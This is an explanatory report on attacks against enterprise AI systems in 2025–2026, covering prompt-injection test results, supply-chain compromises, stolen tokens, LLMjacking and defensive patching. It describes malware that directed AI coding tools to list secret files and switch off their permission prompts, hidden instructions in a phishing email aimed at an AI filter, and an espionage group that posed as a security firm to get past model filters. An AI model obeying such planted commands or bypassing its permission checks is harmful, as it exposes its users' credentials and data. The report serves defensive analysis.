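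An older result shows the same pattern. VentureBeat reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, when it operated a screen without safeguards, succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. The formula predicts 86% after ten attempts and near certainty long before 200, but the measured rate after 200 was 78.6%. The error is smaller over fewer attempts. For Opus 5, which had a rate of 0.4% on one attempt, the formula predicts 5.8% within 15 attempts, and Gray Swan measured 4.8%.

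The formula can also understate the danger, because attackers learn. In the second competition, attacks on several models began to succeed more often after a few thousand attempts, possibly because participants were reusing a method that had worked. A success rate measured over the early attempts would have been too low for the later ones.

If a thousand companies use the same assistant with similar settings, an email sent to all of them may work at most of them or at none, so the attempts aren't independent. A success rate of 0.1% could mean that each email works at one company in a thousand, or that one email in a thousand works at nearly all of them. The average number of victims is the same, but in the second case a successful email would cause a much larger incident.

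### How far test results apply to a company

Tests measure how often attacks succeed, but a company also needs to know how often attackers try. If 1% of attacks succeed, a company attacked once a month would suffer a successful attack about every eight years, while one attacked a hundred times a day would suffer about one a day. Competitions and system cards can't show how often real attackers will try, because whoever runs the tests decides the number of attempts.

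Test attackers also know more than real ones. In the second competition, participants saw the whole conversation up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant usually doesn't know what tools it has or what its user will ask. Anthropic adds that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks. They did not test attackers who plant several messages over time and adjust them to the agent's responses, and such attackers might do better.

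A company's setup can matter more than its choice of model. An agent with no private data and no permission to act can do little harm, even if its model is easily deceived. A more resistant model can still leak data if a connector gives it access to everything and the surrounding software has a gap like the one in Copilot's handling of images. The published rates are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how many companies will suffer a breach.

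## Attacks on enterprise AI systems in practice

Tests of prompt injection show what attackers could do to a company's AI systems, but few of the actual incidents published since 2025 depended on tricking a model. In some incidents, attackers turned an AI tool against its user. In others, they broke in through AI software, used credentials that an AI product had stored, or targeted models and the computing power that runs them.

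### The 90 organisations

In its February 2026 press release, CrowdStrike announced that attackers had exploited AI tools at more than 90 organisations by "injecting malicious prompts". CrowdStrike's full report shows that this figure comes from a single supply-chain attack. In August 2025, an attacker published malicious versions of Nx, a free program that developers use to build software, and CrowdStrike's staff responded to more than 90 customers whose systems were running the code. The figure counts customers that ran the malicious code, whether or not an AI tool followed its instructions.

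The attacker had stolen a credential for publishing Nx on npm, a public store of software packages. Kurmi (2025) reports in *s1ngularity* that the malicious versions appeared late on 26 August and stayed up for just over five hours. When a developer installed or updated Nx, the malware searched the computer for tokens, digital keys that let software log in without a password. It then posted them on a public page under the victim's account on GitHub, a site where developers store code.

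The malware, which Google calls QUIETVAULT, also looked for the AI coding tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. If it found one, it told the tool to list files that might contain secrets and tried to switch off the tool's usual requests for permission. QUIETVAULT was already running with the developer's permissions, so it could give the tool a command directly, as the developer could. This differs from indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document for the tool to read.

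According to *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, an analysis by the cloud security company Wiz, the malware exposed secrets belonging to more than 1,700 users. Wiz and others confirmed that over 2,000 of these secrets were genuine. Attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make more than 6,700 private code repositories public. These belonged to at least 480 accounts, about two-thirds of them organisations.

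AI tools contributed little to this. Wiz examined more than a thousand of the victims and found that about half had one of the three tools installed. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests, and default settings stopped Gemini from searching outside the project folder in almost a quarter of its cases. Many other searches covered only Nx's own folder and produced 14 or 15 harmless files. The attacker rewrote the instructions during the attack, but one new version, which presented the search as an authorised security test, led to refusals.

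The AI tools helped take data in under a quarter of cases. Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files taken this way, so AI accounted for at most about 5% of the confirmed secrets. Ordinary code in QUIETVAULT took the rest.

The claim that attackers exploited AI tools "at more than 90 organizations" is almost certainly too strong. If CrowdStrike's customers resembled Wiz's sample, about 45 of the 90 had an AI tool that the malware could use, and the tool helped to take files from fewer than 23. This estimate is rough, because Wiz counted individual users while CrowdStrike counted customers, and one customer may have had several infected developers.

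#### From one token to a destroyed cloud system

Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack on one of Mandiant's clients. A developer's code editor updated an Nx plugin, which ran QUIETVAULT and exposed the developer's GitHub token. Two days later, a group that Google calls UNC6426 began to explore the company's GitHub account and found the credentials of an automated service. On the third day, the group used them to enter the company's cloud system.

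The service was meant to install new software, but it also had permission to create administrators. UNC6426 created one for itself, copied files, shut down live servers and databases, and made the company's internal code public. The company detected the attack three days after the first infection and removed the intruders' access.

Google Cloud's timeline credits AI with helping QUIETVAULT find files of interest on the developer's computer. But Wiz found that the malware collected GitHub tokens directly, so the attack would probably have worked on a computer with no AI tool. The service's excessive permissions mattered much more than AI did. The group took 72 hours to go from infection to full control of the cloud system, but it did little inside the company's GitHub account for two of those days, so the figure is poor evidence that AI made the attack fast.

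Slow clean-up made the Nx attack worse for other victims too. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than a day after GitHub took down the pages that displayed them. Wiz contacted over 50 large organisations, and the vast majority said they had not known they were affected.

CrowdStrike's report also mentions a real prompt injection, on a much smaller scale. Attackers hid instructions in a phishing email to make an AI system that sorted incoming messages less likely to recognise the email as dangerous. CrowdStrike's analysts describe such attempts as experiments that have not yet worked consistently at scale.

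### AI software as the way in

Langflow, an agent-building platform, had been under attack for more than a year when JadePuffer's agent entered through it. CrowdStrike reports that numerous attackers had exploited the same flaw since April 2025 to steal credentials and install malware. Operators of the Cerber ransomware used it to distribute hundreds of ransom notes, though the number of victims may have been smaller because ransomware often leaves a note in every folder it encrypts.

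Langflow's developers had fixed the flaw, and the US government added it to its list of exploited vulnerabilities on 5 May 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anyone still running the old version in July 2026 had been publicly warned 14 months earlier. The flaw was a serious but familiar kind of error in internet-facing software.

Attackers have also published fake connectors for AI agents. Postmark, a service that sends emails for other companies' software, offers an MCP server that lets AI agents use it. In the third quarter of 2025, attackers published an imitation, postmark-mcp, that also forwarded users' emails to an address the attackers controlled. CrowdStrike's account does not include the number of victims or stolen messages.

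The attackers had to deceive only the person who chose the fake connector, much as criminals have long done with fake browser extensions. The connector needed no hidden instructions, because the attackers would receive the email even if the agent using it behaved exactly as its owner intended.

#### TeamPCP and LiteLLM

LiteLLM has the widest known reach of the AI packages in these cases. It lets a program use models from many companies through one connection, so a computer that runs it is likely to hold access keys for several AI services. On 24 March 2026, a criminal group known as TeamPCP published two malicious versions of the package. Infosecurity Magazine's *TeamPCP Expands Supply Chain Campaign With LiteLLM PyPI Compromise* (2026) reports that these versions stole credentials, tried to spread between servers and installed back doors.

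TeamPCP attacked security tools before it attacked AI software. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* reports that the group compromised the security scanner Trivy on 19 March and tools from the security company Checkmarx on 23 March. In an advisory the day after the LiteLLM attack, the UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) judged that the attackers had probably reached LiteLLM through Trivy. Many companies run scanners like Trivy automatically whenever they build software, so a compromised scanner can collect the credentials they use to publish it.

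It is hard to tell from published figures how much damage the LiteLLM attack did. Infosecurity Magazine reports more than 95 million downloads of the package a month, or about three million a day. But automated systems download the same package repeatedly, and only systems that downloaded one of the two malicious versions received the malware.

Comparitech's *LiteLLM supply chain attack compromises thousands* (2026) cites an early estimate of about 500,000 stolen credentials. One computer can hold dozens of credentials, some of them expired, so the number of victims could be far smaller. Researchers had confirmed that the 2,000 secrets from the Nx attack were genuine, so the two figures aren't comparable.

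Developers noticed the LiteLLM attack because of a bug in the malware. According to Trend Micro (2026), the malware kept starting copies of itself until the computer crashed. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for longer.

Later attacks on software packages used methods similar to TeamPCP's, but it is unclear who carried them out. Unit 42 describes a campaign called Mini Shai-Hulud in which one compromised account led to 32 malicious packages, with two more waves in May 2026. Someone had published the malware's source code, so any competent attacker could have copied the methods.

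North Korean attackers have also targeted AI developers. CrowdStrike reported in August 2026 that a group it calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA had inserted a malicious package into 131 "Mastra AI frameworks". Mastra is a single framework for building AI agents, so the 131 were probably separate packages within it. The figure does not measure how many companies installed the altered software.

AI packages are attractive targets because developers often install them on machines that hold valuable keys. But attackers used the same methods against security scanners and other ordinary software. In November 2025, for example, attackers compromised 690 npm packages to spread a credential-stealing program called ShaiHulud. In all these attacks, the developer trusted a package that an attacker had changed, and the AI model played no part in that decision.

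### Why a chatbot's tokens opened other companies' data

In August 2025, attackers stole tokens from Drift, a chatbot that the American company Salesloft sells for use on other companies' websites. They used the tokens to take data from Drift's customers. Google, which calls the attackers UNC6395, said at the time that more than 700 organisations might be affected.

A sales chatbot needs access to a company's records to recognise existing customers and save the details of new ones. The arrangement works like this:

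1. An administrator at the company logs in to its customer database, often one run by Salesforce, and approves the chatbot's access.
2. The database issues a token to the chatbot's maker.
3. The chatbot presents the token whenever it needs data. Nobody has to enter the password again or confirm the login on a phone, because the chatbot must be able to work without a person present.
4. The chatbot's maker stores the tokens of all its customers.

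A thief who copies those stored tokens can use them too. The thief's requests to each database then look as if they come from the approved chatbot. The customers may have strong passwords and a second check on every employee's login, but neither applies to requests made with a token. One break-in at the supplier can therefore expose the data of hundreds of companies that the thief never attacked directly.

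Mandiant's description of UNC6395 does not name the company from which the group stole the tokens. The group used the tokens to enter customers' systems, then downloaded code and searched it for more credentials and keys. A customer that cancelled only the stolen token might therefore have remained exposed through other keys the group had found.

Broad permissions can increase the damage. Mandiant's investigators found connections that needed only minimal access but had much more. For example, a connection meant only to read a company's activity logs might also be able to change or delete its stored files.

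The attackers did not need to manipulate Drift's chatbot, so a calendar or survey tool with the same stored tokens would have exposed the same data. But AI products may make such thefts more common, because an assistant is more useful when it can access more of a company's information. Compare the Cloud's *Sophos finds AI compressing cyberattack timelines from weeks to days* (2026) reports that AI service keys, coding agents and similar credentials are gaining privileged access faster than companies are setting rules for them. Sophos, which made the finding, sells protection for such systems.

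Compromised suppliers were still a fairly uncommon way in, accounting for 5% of the 2025 intrusions in which Mandiant could identify the initial method. That share includes suppliers with no AI product. But a single theft like the one at Drift can affect far more organisations than Mandiant investigates, so this share understates how many companies were affected.

### AI as the thing stolen or destroyed

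#### Running models at someone else's expense

CrowdStrike tested what thieves do with stolen cloud credentials by leaving credentials for a decoy system in a public GitHub repository. One attacker used them to explore the account, then tried to run a Claude model in seven of the cloud provider's regions. The attacker may have been looking for a region where the model was available, or trying to get around each region's usage limits.

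SiliconANGLE reports a larger case of LLMjacking in May 2026, in which an attacker used a compromised account to gain administrator privileges at a cloud provider's model service. The attacker completed the form that customers had to submit before using the models, then sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes, until the service began to limit them.

That is more than 1,600 requests a second, but their total cost is hard to estimate. The same number of requests could cost tens of dollars if they were short questions to a cheap model, or tens of thousands if they contained long documents for an expensive one. Some of the requests may also have failed.

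LLMjacking requires a valid key or account, but the victim's AI model doesn't have to malfunction. Criminals needed the same kind of access for older schemes that mined cryptocurrency on stolen cloud accounts, and AI has mainly given them a new use for it.

#### Copying a model through its answers

In model extraction, an attacker sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to train another model to behave similarly. The new model can gain some of the original's abilities without the attacker stealing the original's files. Mandiant, which calls this a distillation attack, warns in its yearly report that it threatens the owners of valuable models, but the warning is one sentence long and includes no case or estimate of losses.

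A security patch can't remove this weakness, because a model has to give useful answers to its customers. Each request may look legitimate, and the volume and pattern of requests may be the only signs of an attack. The main potential victims are companies that develop models or have trained one on their own specialised data. A company that only rents access to someone else's model has much less to lose, since a copy would mainly harm the developer.

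Spies can also steal AI technology by breaking into the developer's network. SME Channels' *AI Race Is Fueling a New Wave of Cyber Espionage* (2026) reports CrowdStrike's finding that groups linked to China are spying more on technology companies to obtain AI capabilities. Such thefts may matter a great deal strategically, but intruders can copy a model's files with the same methods they would use to copy aircraft designs.

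#### JadePuffer's return

In July 2026, within 17 days of Sysdig's first report, JadePuffer's operator returned to the same Langflow server with new ransomware called ENCFORGE. According to Sysdig (2026), the first campaign used improvised scripts and the database's own encryption function, whereas ENCFORGE is a finished program built for AI systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *JadePuffer Returns With Ransomware Designed to Wipe AI Models* reports that it looks for about 180 file types, including trained models and the indexes that AI assistants use to search documents. It also encrypts training data.

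Security Magazine quotes an estimate that rebuilding one customised model would take weeks or months and cost between $75,000 and $500,000. The accompanying claim that encrypted models cannot be restored after the attacker wipes them is true only if the company has no separate copy. A company could restore its own models from a backup and download any publicly available model again. The loss would be worst for a company that kept its only copies of a model and its training data on the same server, because ENCFORGE could encrypt both at once.

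This attack may have caused no such loss, because the Langflow server was probably a decoy and any models on it may have been bait. ENCFORGE is good evidence that somebody wants to hold companies' models to ransom, but the attack on that server doesn't show that anybody has succeeded. The operator again used the old Langflow flaw, which an ordinary update would have fixed.

### What surveys count as an AI breach

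Surveys cover far more companies than case reports, and some give alarming figures. They differ mainly because they count different things.

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach* studies, which the research firm Ponemon Institute carries out, give the lowest figure. IBM (2025) reported in its announcement of the 2025 edition that 13% of organisations had suffered breaches of "AI models or applications", and that 97% of those lacked proper access controls for AI. American Banker's *How AI is changing the cost of a data breach* gives the sample as 600 organisations, so about 78 had such a breach and all but two or three lacked the controls.

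IBM studies only organisations that have already had a data breach, so the 13% is a share of those organisations. The share of all companies would be much smaller at any realistic breach rate. For example, if one company in five (an invented figure) had a breach in a given year, and 13% of those breaches involved AI, fewer than 3% of all companies would be affected.

The 97% is also hard to interpret because IBM's headline doesn't give the matching figure for companies without an AI breach. If, say, only half of those companies lacked access controls, the 97% would suggest that the controls prevent breaches, but if 95% lacked them, it would be weak evidence about the cause. And a respondent whose AI system has just leaked data may well conclude that its controls were not "proper", even if they had seemed adequate before.

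The 2026 edition covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026 (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* reports that the researchers interviewed more than 3,500 security and business leaders, almost six per organisation. Several interviews at each organisation should give a more reliable account than one person's answers to a form, but they can't reveal an intrusion that nobody noticed.

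Joos (2026), in *92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic access controls*, reports a figure comparable to the earlier 97%. The five-point fall is probably not meaningful, because it would amount to roughly four companies if about as many had AI-related incidents as in 2025.

Joos also writes that the problem "rarely starts with the model itself", citing a finding that about one in five affected companies were attacked through a connected application, a compromised programming interface or a misconfigured cloud service. That finding alone doesn't explain how the other four-fifths were attacked. The 2025 edition offers stronger support, since it lists supply-chain compromise as the most common cause of AI security incidents, according to ASIS International's *Global Data Breach Costs Drop*. The attacks on Nx, LiteLLM and Drift are consistent with this.

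Among IBM's figures, the share of security incidents involving "shadow AI" (AI tools that employees use without the company's approval) grew fastest. It more than doubled in a year, to 43%, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Employees' use of AI was growing anyway, so shadow AI would appear in more incidents even if it caused none of them. An incident can also involve shadow AI without an attack on an AI system, for example if an employee pastes customer records into an unapproved chatbot.

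Other security companies used broader questions and got higher figures:

| Survey | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2025 | A breach of AI models or applications, among organisations with a data breach | 13% |
| Proofpoint, 2026 | A "suspicious or confirmed" AI-related incident | 42% |
| Check Point | An "AI-related security incident" | 54% |
| Kiteworks, 2026 | Any cybersecurity breach or AI-related incident | 80% |

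Proofpoint's figure, reported by CIO Influence (2026), includes suspicions that may have been wrong. Check Point surveyed 1,042 security and IT professionals, and IT Brew's *54% of cybersecurity and IT pros faced ‘AI-related security incident’* notes that "AI-related security incident" could cover anything from a deleted database to a tricked chatbot. Kiteworks surveyed 459 professionals, and Petri's *80% of Organizations Reported AI or Cybersecurity Incidents in The Past Year* (2026) notes that a company could count towards the 80% without any incident involving AI.

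Each survey asked a different question, so these figures can't show a rise from 13% to 80%. Asking similar companies the same narrow question every year could show a trend, but respondents could still report only what their companies had noticed and correctly identified. Self-reports are better evidence about what respondents know directly, such as whether their company has a policy on AI use.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) draws on the company's investigations, malware research and monitoring of more than 625,000 customers, rather than on a survey. The customer count is the number of organisations Sophos can observe, not the number that had an AI-related breach. Compare the Cloud reports its finding that abuse of logins and other identities has become the main way ransomware attackers get in, for the first time in over three years. This fits the incidents in which attackers stole tokens,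 although most ransomware victims presumably lost ordinary employee accounts.

Sophos' *71% of Organizations Suffered At Least One Identity Breach* (2026) reports on a survey of 5,000 IT and security leaders in 17 countries. It found that 71% of organisations had at least one identity-related breach in a year, and that organisations reported three incidents on average. It attributes the breaches mainly to human error and poor management of accounts that belong to software. AI agents use such accounts, but many older programs do too, so the 71% figure does not measure attacks on AI.

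### How many attacks needed a weakness peculiar to AI

One way to separate AI-specific attacks from ordinary ones is to ask whether an attack would still have worked if every model had ignored all malicious instructions. The table applies this test to ten incidents or series of incidents from the investigators' reports.

| Incident | How the attackers got what they wanted | Did it need a weakness peculiar to AI? |
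|---|---|---|
| Langflow, from April 2025 | Flaw in an internet-facing server | No |
| Nx, August 2025 | Altered software package | No, though it used AI tools |
| Drift, August 2025 | Stolen tokens | No |
| Fake Postmark connector, 2025 | Imitation of trusted software | No |
| Hidden text in a phishing email, 2025 | Instructions to an AI email filter | Yes |
| CrowdStrike's decoy account, 2025 | Exposed credentials | No |
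| LiteLLM, March 2026 | Altered software package | No |
| Mastra, reported August 2026 | Altered software package | No |
| Cloud model service, May 2026 | Compromised account | No |
| JadePuffer's return, July 2026 | Flaw in an internet-facing server | No |

Only the phishing email relied on a weakness specific to AI systems, and CrowdStrike's analysts did not consider the technique reliable. Model extraction would also exploit such a weakness, but Mandiant's warning describes no particular incident. The Postmark case is debatable because MCP connectors exist to serve AI systems, but the attackers succeeded by imitating a trusted supplier and did not need the model to make a mistake.

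CrowdStrike is therefore right that attackers target enterprise AI systems, but they mostly do so as they would any software that holds valuable credentials or has an unpatched flaw. AI tools can still add to the risk, because each new assistant or agent can bring another server to update, another package to trust and another set of keys to protect. A company that had never installed Langflow or connected Drift would have avoided those attacks.

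The count probably understates prompt injection, because it includes only incidents that somebody found, understood and chose to publish. Investigators have years of practice at recognising altered packages and stolen passwords, but a successful prompt injection can look like authorised use in a company's records. Developers discovered the LiteLLM theft because their computers crashed, whereas an injection might have no visible effect.

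## Defending against faster attacks

When security software detects an intruder, somebody has to work out whether the alarm is real, decide what to do and cut the intruder off. CrowdStrike reports an average breakout time of 29 minutes, which is a rough limit for completing these steps, because an intruder who has reached a second machine is harder to remove. The minutes in this table are made up to illustrate where a response loses time.

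| Step | Staff do everything | AI triages, staff decide | Software isolates at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software raises an alert | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Alert waits in a queue | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Triage: is it real? | 20 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision by someone with authority | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Containment | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 58 | 26 | 7 |

Staff who do everything themselves cut the intruder off after 58 minutes, by which time the average intruder has been moving around the network for half an hour. If they halved the time for triage and the decision, they would still need about 41 minutes, and the average intruder would already be moving by then.

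An AI model that investigates each alert as it arrives removes the queue and most of the triage. That brings the total to 26 minutes, only three minutes less than the average intruder takes. To respond much faster, the company has to make the decision in advance, with a rule that lets software act without asking anyone.

Even seven minutes would have been too slow at the American law firm where data theft began after about four minutes, and far too slow for the 27-second breakout. Only barriers that are already in place help against such fast attacks. The law firm's firewall was one, but it delayed the intruders only briefly.

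### Automatic isolation

Security software isolates a computer by blocking all its network connections except the one to the security team. It isolates an account by canceling the account's open sessions and access tokens and requiring a new login. A company needs to do both, because an intruder with a stolen password can log in from another machine.

Companies disagree about how much of this to leave to software. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) recommends that a model investigate every alert but that people decide on containment. It also recommends agreeing beforehand who can authorise containment and how fast. Palo Alto Networks recommends AI that contains threats "at machine speed". In the example, Anthropic's approach takes 26 minutes and Palo Alto Networks' takes seven.

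The argument for keeping a person involved is that false alarms can disrupt work. Suppose a company gets 1,000 alerts a day, one of them real, and its software wrongly isolates 1% of the harmless ones. Each day, about ten employees would lose the use of their computers so that the software could stop one intruder. That might be acceptable for laptops but not for a hospital's patient records, so an organization could let software isolate laptops and ordinary accounts while people decide about critical servers.

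There is little public evidence of how well automatic isolation works. In 2025, Microsoft said its AI defences had helped cut response times from hours to seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily*. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing which responses Microsoft timed, since software has long been able to block a known malicious file within seconds. Anthropic suggests that companies run a two-week trial in which a model and a human reviewer judge the same type of alert. The trial would measure how often they agree, but not how many intruders both miss.

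### Other measures and the evidence for them

Mandiant advises companies to treat minor malware alerts as urgent, because one criminal group can now pass access to another within seconds. A small infection that staff might once have cleaned up the next day can lead to a ransomware attack. But acting on every minor alert takes a lot of staff time, so the advice is realistic mainly for companies that automate triage. Mandiant bases the advice on what investigators saw in past cases rather than on a comparison of companies that do and don't follow it.

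Multi-factor authentication, which adds a second check to the password, prevents over 99% of unauthorised access attempts, according to the same Microsoft figures from 2025. This doesn't mean it prevents 99% of breaches, because most of those attempts are probably bulk password guessing. In the ConnectWise campaign, attackers made 2,900 login attempts a minute, so even a 1% success rate would have meant 29 successful logins a minute. Mandiant warns that attackers who talk to their victims often get past ordinary forms of multi-factor authentication.

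Phishing-resistant login prevents many of those attacks. With a passkey, the employee's phone or computer holds a secret key and uses it to answer a challenge from the website. The key works only for the genuine site's address, so an attacker can't use a fake login page to collect anything reusable. Texted codes lack this protection because a victim can type one into a fake page or read it out over the phone. Microsoft lists passkeys among the best safeguards. Passkeys don't help when a thief steals a token after the login, as happened at Drift, or when a victim approves the attacker's device on the genuine login page.

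Network separation divides a company's systems so that a break-in on one machine doesn't open the rest. *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever* (deSouza, 2026) recommends it to contain break-ins through internet-facing devices. Anthropic considers it only a backstop, arguing that barriers that only make an attack tedious, such as extra hops between machines, lose much of their value against AI agents, which don't tire. Anthropic prefers servers that accept connections only from specific programs, and credentials tied to a particular device.

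Both views are expert judgement. Researchers could test them by giving the same agent two versions of a simulated network like AISI's, one divided and one open. So far the evidence is mainly anecdotal. In the ARTEX case, for example, a victim's security software blocked the agent's attempts to reach the servers that control the network.

Protected backups make an intruder's speed matter less, although they don't slow the intruder down. Mandiant found ransomware groups deleting backups and attacking the systems that run a company's virtual machines. It advises keeping backups outside the company's main login system, in storage that nobody can alter, so that an intruder with an administrator's password can't destroy them. JadePuffer's agent threw away its encryption key, and in such a case a separate copy is the only way to recover the data. Backups don't prevent data theft, and more extortion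 groups now steal data without encrypting it.

### Finding flaws with AI

Defenders can also use AI to find and fix software flaws before an attack. Google's AI agent Big Sleep searches code for unknown flaws, and another agent, CodeMender, writes fixes. deSouza, who runs Google's security products business, says the company has used both for years alongside older automated tools, but doesn't say how many flaws they have found or fixed.

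Microsoft has published more about its own system, MDASH, which uses many AI agents and models from several developers. The agents first work out which parts of a program can receive data from outsiders. They then scan those parts for possible flaws, debate whether each one is real, and try to prove it exists by building an input that crashes the program.

Microsoft's *Beyond the benchmark* reports that MDASH produced a crash in 96.5% of the 1,507 tasks in CyberGym, a test built from real flaws. But those flaws were already known, MDASH received a description of each, and a crash counted even if a different flaw caused it. Of the 52 failures, 34 came at the last stage, when MDASH couldn't build a working input. Newer models solved 19 to 23 of the 52.

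MDASH's results on Windows are more convincing. Microsoft lists ten flaws that the system found and the company fixed in one month's updates, including two rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Microsoft owns the code, employs the engineers who repair it and can send the update to customers itself.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which started on 7 April 2026, gives companies and open-source organisations access to Claude Mythos models so that they can find flaws in important software. Anthropic also searches open-source programs itself, reports the flaws it finds to each program's maintainers, many of whom are volunteers, and publishes a ledger of these findings. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products, so it covers only part of the project.

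### Why repair is slower than discovery

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's records, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. VulnCheck called this "a staggering failure". The count also includes 4,866 findings that Anthropic had reported to maintainers but that weren't marked as fixed. Poireault (2026) covered the same count in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

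Some of those 4,866 have a fix. Anthropic (2026) counts 629 patched flaws because it includes fixes that maintainers released but the ledger didn't record. The repaired share is 0.6% if one divides 217 by all the findings, and 12% if one divides 629 by the 5,087 that Anthropic had reported. The 12% is fairer to the maintainers, who can't fix flaws they haven't been told about. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the model that finds the flaws, so each had a reason to prefer its own figure.

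Even on Anthropic's count, repair is falling behind. Openwall (2026) quoted the company's figures from May, which allow a comparison.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to have a fix | 97 | 629 |
| Not known to have a fix | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and released about three fixes a day. At three fixes a day, they would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Anthropic sent no more. The true backlog is smaller than 4,458 because many of the reports were recent and some will turn out to be wrong, but the gap between reports and fixes is too large for those reasons to explain fully.

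A model can report a suspected flaw in minutes, but someone then has to reproduce it, judge its severity, write a fix that doesn't break other features, test it and release it. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of the 37,966 findings. They confirmed 94% of those, but only 1,862 had reached maintainers through this process. Anthropic calls this human review "the rate limiting step". It has also sent maintainers 3,225 findings without independent review, sometimes at their request, leaving the maintainers to review them.

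Reports about curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggest how much work that can be. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers had assessed 25 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. Curl is only one of 680 programs, and its code has been checked unusually thoroughly, so its results may not be typical. But an analysis that Cornelißen cites suggests that Claude exaggerates severity more widely. Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly every flaw is rated urgent, maintainers can't use the ratings to decide what to fix first.

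AI can also help with repairs. Anthropic argues that checking a proposed fix is quicker than writing one, and advises people who report flaws to include a fix and a working demonstration. Money for the extra work may also help. Poireault (2026), in *Red Hat's Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities*, reports that a project run by an IBM subsidiary had dealt with 400 open-source flaws by early October. That isn't far below Glasswing's 629, although the two sets of flaws may differ greatly in difficulty.

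### Shorter deadlines

A released fix protects only those who install it. In *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, Heaton (2026) cites Verizon's yearly study of breaches, which found that organisations fully repaired only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of exploited vulnerabilities. The median time to patch rose from 32 days to 43. Attackers were using the BeyondTrust flaw within four days of its disclosure.

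On 10 June 2026, the American cybersecurity agency CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the most dangerous flaws within three calendar days. They can install the fix, switch the system off or take it off the internet (Satter, 2026, *US shortens cyber fix window to three days as AI threats rise*). Previously they had 14 to 21 days for most exploited flaws (陳, 2026, *美國CISA改漏洞管理規則，最高風險漏洞3天內須修補*). CISA (2026) gave attackers' use of AI as one reason for the change, though it wrote only that AI "may further narrow" the time available.

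The deadline depends on four questions: whether the machine is exposed to the internet, whether attackers already use the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much control it gives them. If a flaw meets all four conditions, agencies must fix it within three days and check for intruders who got in earlier, according to CyberScoop. Tenable, which sells vulnerability scanners, reads the order as applying the same rule to any exploited flaw that gives an attacker total control, even on a machine that isn't exposed. Agencies have two weeks for many other flaws and up to two months, or longer, for the least serious.

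Delaying fixes for minor flaws is as important as speeding up fixes for serious ones, because attackers exploit so few new flaws that an agency rushing to install every fix would waste most of its effort.

Even a three-day deadline comes too late for some victims, because CISA lists a flaw as exploited only after somebody has used it. The deadline protects agencies that the first attackers haven't reached yet. On 27 October, for example, CISA gave agencies until that Thursday to act on PHP2Shell (DiMolfetta (2026), in *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*). That deadline fell eight days after the fixes and 12 days after the first known attempts. The check for earlier intruders matters because attackers may already have broken in by then. Agencies had until early December to adopt the new rules in full, so it is too soon to say whether the rules prevent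 break-ins.

### What faster patching costs

Every update can break something that worked before, and the number of fixes has grown sharply. Krebs on Security reported in *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026, more than in any earlier full year, and credited language models for the volume. If each fix had a hypothetical one in 10,000 chance of disrupting a given company, the risk of disruption would be 1% in a month with 100 fixes and about 13% in a month with 1,400. No company uses every Microsoft product, but the risk grows with the number of fixes a company installs.

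Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the US director of national intelligence attributed the security agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages shared a cause or came from a cyberattack, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage. Only the security agency's outage is therefore evidence that hurried patching does damage.

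Software makers can make it safer to install updates quickly. Microsoft's *Evolving Windows vulnerability management to meet the speed of AI-powered discovery* (2026) describes updates that need no restart and a way to reverse one faulty change while keeping the rest of the update. People still review AI-written fixes. Anthropic advises companies to install updates automatically wherever they can tolerate an outage, and to patch internet-facing programs within 24 hours of an exploit becoming available.

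Another danger of automatic updates is that attackers distribute malware as updates. deSouza describes a conflict between installing new versions at once and staying with versions the company already trusts. The malicious versions of Nx were available for only a few hours, so a developer who waited a day before installing any new package would have avoided them. But the same wait would leave a security flaw unpatched for an extra day. A company can reduce the conflict by installing security fixes for internet-facing systems immediately and delaying routine updates to developers' tools.

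### What model developers can hold back

Developers of AI models can make attacks harder by controlling who uses their most capable systems. They ban accounts they catch being used for attacks, but a banned attacker can buy a stolen account or use a service that pools many accounts. They also run filters that block dangerous requests. Such requests are hard to identify in cybersecurity because a defender testing a system and a criminal attacking it may ask for exactly the same thing. The espionage group GTG-1002 exploited this by posing as a security firm.

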